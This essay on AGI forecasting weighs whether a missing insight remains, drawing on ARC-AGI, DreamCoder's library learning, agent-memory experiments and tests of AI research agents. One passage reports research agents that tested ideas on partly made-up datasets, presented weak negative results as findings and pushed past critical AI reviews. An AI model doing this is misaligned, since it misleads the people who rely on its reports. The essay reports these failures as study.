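1. General intelligence requires the ability to recombine knowledge at test time, meaning while working on a new task.
2. Reasoning models have this ability.
3. No other ability of comparable importance is missing.

If all three are true, general intelligence now requires only engineering and computing power, and a forecaster doesn't have to allow years for someone to find a new idea.

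In ARC Prize's o3 post, Chollet accepted the first two premises but not the third. He didn't consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He wrote that we will know AGI is here when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

His test can show that something is missing, but not what it is. Versions 2 and 3 of ARC-AGI both exposed a large gap between people and the models of the time, and AI systems have since closed most of it in each case. So a model that fails on a new kind of puzzle may only need more of the same training, or it may need a new idea, which a company may then find and keep secret. OpenAI publishes too little about Astra for outsiders to tell whether it needed more of the same training or a new idea.

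### Two definitions of AGI

The first premise depends on what you mean by general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't combine its knowledge in new ways fails this definition. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI once defined AGI as an automated system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Chollet grants that a model which only recalls and applies stored programs can reach any level of skill at any task, given the right training data. Such a model could do much of the world's paid work without inventing anything. It would fall short only on work that nobody could have prepared it for, and no one has measured how much of the economy that is.

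These definitions account for part of the disagreement over Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told Fortune that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once predicted. His argument is about useful work, since he connected AGI's arrival with Astra's ability to operate ordinary software.

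Astra used fewer moves than people on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, arguing that such tightly bounded games don't represent the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Marcus also disputed Brockman's claim.

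The second premise holds in a modest form. Yuan's models applied functions in combinations they had never practised, and Astra works out the rules of games it has never seen. The premise only requires the combination to be new, so it holds whether a model searches through many candidates or writes the right one on its first attempt. It is much less certain how far from its training a model can recombine what it has learned. Chollet rated this ability very low in March 2026, but after Astra's release in September he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

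That leaves the third premise, which carries most of the weight in a forecast.

### How a program search can keep what it finds

A person who solves the flip-and-paint puzzle has learned something that may help with the next one, but a plain program search starts every puzzle with the same five instructions. The best-known remedy is library learning, in which the system adds useful pieces of its solutions to the language it searches in.

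*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) does this by repeating a cycle of three phases. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, and a neural network suggests which functions to try. In the abstraction phase, it finds pieces that its solutions have in common and adds them to its library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it writes random programs with the enlarged library, treats what they do as practice problems, and trains the neural network on the solutions.

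The second phase is hard because the common piece may not be visible in the code. One of DreamCoder's programs doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number, each in its own roundabout way. DreamCoder rewrote both programs into equivalent forms, of which there were about 10^14, until the same fragment appeared in each. That fragment was a function, which programmers call "map", that applies any given operation to every item in a list. DreamCoder could then use it as a single step.

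Adding a function isn't free. Suppose the flip-and-paint solver stores "flip left to right, paint red" as a sixth instruction, and all instructions are equally likely:

| Next puzzle needs | Chance of the right program before | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, paint, then shift down | 1 in 125 | 1 in 36 |
| Three of the other instructions | 1 in 125 | 1 in 216 |

The first puzzle now takes two steps where it used to take three. The second still takes three, and there is one more wrong turning at each. A new function therefore pays for itself only if it comes up often enough. DreamCoder decides by choosing the library that minimizes

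length of the library + total length of all solutions rewritten with it

A piece that appears in ten solutions shortens all ten and adds its own length to the library only once, but it saves nothing if it appears in just one solution. The neural network reduces the remaining search by giving low probabilities to functions that look irrelevant to the task.

On list problems, DreamCoder built about 20 functions from 109 training tasks. It first learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and then used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls, and found the program in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning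 and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem.

Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of their system that stored every solution whole, without looking for shared pieces. The full system solved more new problems in every domain they tried, so finding what answers have in common is a stronger form of learning than remembering them.

DreamCoder has its own limits. People chose its starting functions and training tasks, each domain got a separate library, and it worked on tasks whose solutions a computer could check. In Chollet's design, as The Decoder describes it, deep learning would instead extract the reusable pieces from very large datasets, and a single library would serve all domains.

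### What agents keep in 2026

A reasoning model can discover something during a chain of thought and lose it when the conversation ends. The developer can put such discoveries into the weights through further training, as happened with the shortcuts in Abdulsalam's experiments. But a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything it learns in use has to go into notes, files or stored programs that the harness shows it later.

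Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared these two kinds of memory on the same tasks. They took 25 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and served each one eight times, always with a new input and often after a long gap. Each worked example a system asked for cost one point and so did each wrong answer, while failing altogether cost 16. At the end they froze the system and tested it on new inputs for the same 25 puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never met. The table shows how many points memory saved, compared with the same system when the researchers wiped its memory before every puzzle:

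| Model | What it kept | Saved on known puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Worked examples, stored automatically | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | A tested program for each puzzle, stored automatically | 81% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes and programs, with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes, without expert instructions | −1% | −1% |
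| Qwen3.5-9B | Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Of the savings on new puzzles, only the last is distinguishable from zero.

Part of the trouble with notes was that the harness often failed to show the model the right ones. Without expert instructions, GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before receiving the next puzzle. GLM saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told agents to write, test, store and reuse a program for each puzzle, three different harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% on known puzzles. Better software could fix much of this problem without any new idea.

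No agent got a measurable head start on unfamiliar puzzles. Storing common pieces might have given one, since all 400 of the ARC-AGI-1 training rules can be written with the same 160 functions. But the expert instructions asked for one program per puzzle, which resembles the version of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions. Nobody tried rewriting the stored programs to find what they shared, so the experiment doesn't show that a harness with real library learning would fail too.

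Changing the weights helped with new puzzles. The untrained Qwen model solved 18 of the 100 puzzles with its harness, and the trained one solved 47 to 52. Some of the gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler setup without one. The rest apparently came from getting better at this kind of puzzle.

The training method dates from 2011, which suggests that no breakthrough is necessary. However, it needs a stronger model to show the learner what to do in each situation the learner gets into, and a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from. Lenton and colleagues also tried two kinds of training without a teacher, and neither succeeded, though their models were small and larger ones might do better. If a strong model can improve its own weights from a few hundred experiences, retention is an engineering problem rather than a missing ingredient.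 So far, the evidence of such improvement comes only from learners with a teacher.

Agents also struggle with longer professional work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one job. In one task, an agent reviews bug fixes to list those that affect a company's chip, and later has to use the list to patch the chip and write to customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but agents can keep notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

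Those scores understate how often the agent passes an assignment it reaches, because a single failure ends the ladder and every later assignment counts as failed. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 23% of the ladders and pass about 45% of the assignments, which is very close to the real result. To pass an assignment, the agent has to meet every criterion, and there are 27 on average. If it met each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about three quarters of the time. We also can't tell from the scores whether agents learned along the way. A constant pass rate could mean that they didn't, or that learning made up for assignments getting harder. Finding out would require wiping the agent's memory between assignments, as Lenton and colleagues did.

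### Efficiency

ARC Prize's definition of AGI includes efficiency, so the answer depends on whether you count moves or money. Astra uses fewer moves than people, but its best run cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers. The cost gap was smaller for o3, which at its cheaper setting cost $26 for a puzzle that a person would solve for about $5.

Most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to turn up. ARC Prize also estimated that the brain's energy use, at 20 watts, would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. Astra's cost is a retail price that also has to cover hardware and staff, so the ratio of the two figures wouldn't be a fair comparison of energy use.

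A high price is probably not a missing ingredient. The price of Astra's performance would match the human fee in a little under five years if it halved every year, or in about 17 months if it fell tenfold every year. In 2024, Chollet expected o3's costs to fall steeply and told readers to plan for AI that could compete with human work on price.

Chollet's 2019 measure also counts everything a system practised before the test. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Without knowing what was in the training data, nobody outside the company can work out how efficiently Astra turns experience into skill. DreamCoder typically learned a domain from 100 to 200 tasks in about a day, on 20 to 100 ordinary processors. This shows that a system with well-chosen starting functions can learn a narrow field from little experience, but not how to get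 the breadth of a language model with similarly little experience and computing.

How much this matters depends on the work. A model can get as much practice in code and mathematics as a company is willing to pay for. But in a job with only a few hundred past cases, a person who learns from ten examples has an advantage, even over a cheaper model.

### Work without an answer key

A program graded the roughly 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from. If the answers had been research papers that each took an expert a day to judge, grading them would have taken about 23,000 years of full-time work.

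It would therefore be no surprise if models improved faster at tasks that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is happening and describe "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think most tests of that possibility use tasks that are easy to check.

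Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

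The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Each finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

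The agents also had a fairly good evaluator. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. None recommended acceptance, but the agents just added caveats and continued. In terms of program search, the prior and the evaluator both worked reasonably well, but the agents failed to drop a bad candidate and spend the remaining budget on a better one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them.

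Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The models also came before Astra. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on the experiment, so their essay isn't independent support for it. Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring performance on open-ended tasks at least twice. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

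People don't have a reliable evaluator for research either. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Researchers still abandon dead ends despite such noisy feedback. So the missing ingredient may be a skill that models could learn from the right kind of practice, rather than a perfect evaluator. Nobody has yet shown how to provide that practice at the scale reinforcement learning seems to need.

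### Who still expects a breakthrough?

The usual evidence that experts think an ingredient is missing is a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 people it surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now old, and "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. Someone who had plain language models in mind could have given that answer and later decided that reasoning models were the new approach that was needed. Chollet reasoned that way about o3. He wrote that enlarging the models of 2019 to 2023 would never have produced its scores, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

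In 2026, the people who think an ingredient is missing disagree about what it is. Lenton and colleagues put their hopes in methods that update the weights from very little data. Chollet's company, Ndea, is trying to build the design he recommends. Marcus points to open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. None of them has shown that current methods can't reach general intelligence.

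### What should a forecaster change?

The readings of a chain of thought have different consequences for the two inputs that matter most in a forecast:

| View | Chance that AGI needs an unknown insight | Where more computing power helps |
|---|---|---|
| Program search | Lower it, because one such insight has already arrived. Keep some for retention and open-ended work. | In answering as well as training, mainly where something can check the candidates. |
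| Retrieval | Keep it high for tasks unlike anything in training. Lower it if AGI only means doing familiar work. | In training, by covering more kinds of task in advance. |
| Mechanism doesn't matter | Make no separate allowance, and extrapolate from performance. | Wherever it has raised scores so far. |

The program-search reading doesn't justify dropping the allowance for a missing insight, because a model could find a new procedure and fail to retain it an hour later. The retrieval reading doesn't imply that AGI is far off, either. If developers can generate practice tasks for nearly every kind of paid work, a model that only adapts familiar procedures could meet OpenAI's old definition of AGI while failing to meet ARC Prize's.

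Ignoring the mechanism is sensible for the near future, since scores have often risen faster than seemed possible under theories of the models' limits. But you still have to choose which scores to use. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks, put Astra clearly first, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pixel Magazine reported both results in the same week. TNW points out that many outlets compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in one harness with Sol's in another. You also need a view about the mechanism to judge whether progress on tasks with an answer key will spread to tasks without one, because you can't determine that from a trend line.

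Changing your mind about the mechanism should usually move your forecast less than people expect. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that AGI needs another insight. You give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years if it needs one, and 70% if it doesn't. Your overall forecast is then 46%. If you lower the 60% to 40% because of the evidence for program search, the forecast rises to 54%.

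The change is smaller still if you expect missing insights to turn up quickly. With 60% in place of 30%, the same change of mind raises the forecast from 64% to 66%. Recent history gives some support for the higher figure. By Chollet's account, language models lacked recombination in 2023 and had it by the end of 2024. But that is only one case, and nobody keeps a list of the insights that failed to arrive.

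Computing power and insight may not stay separate either. If agents could do open-ended research, a company could spend its computing budget on looking for the missing idea, and the two columns of the table would partly merge. Kirgis and colleagues' agents couldn't do such research in mid-2026. An early sign of change would be agents that abandon a failing research plan and find a better one, which would be stronger evidence than another record on a benchmark with an answer key.
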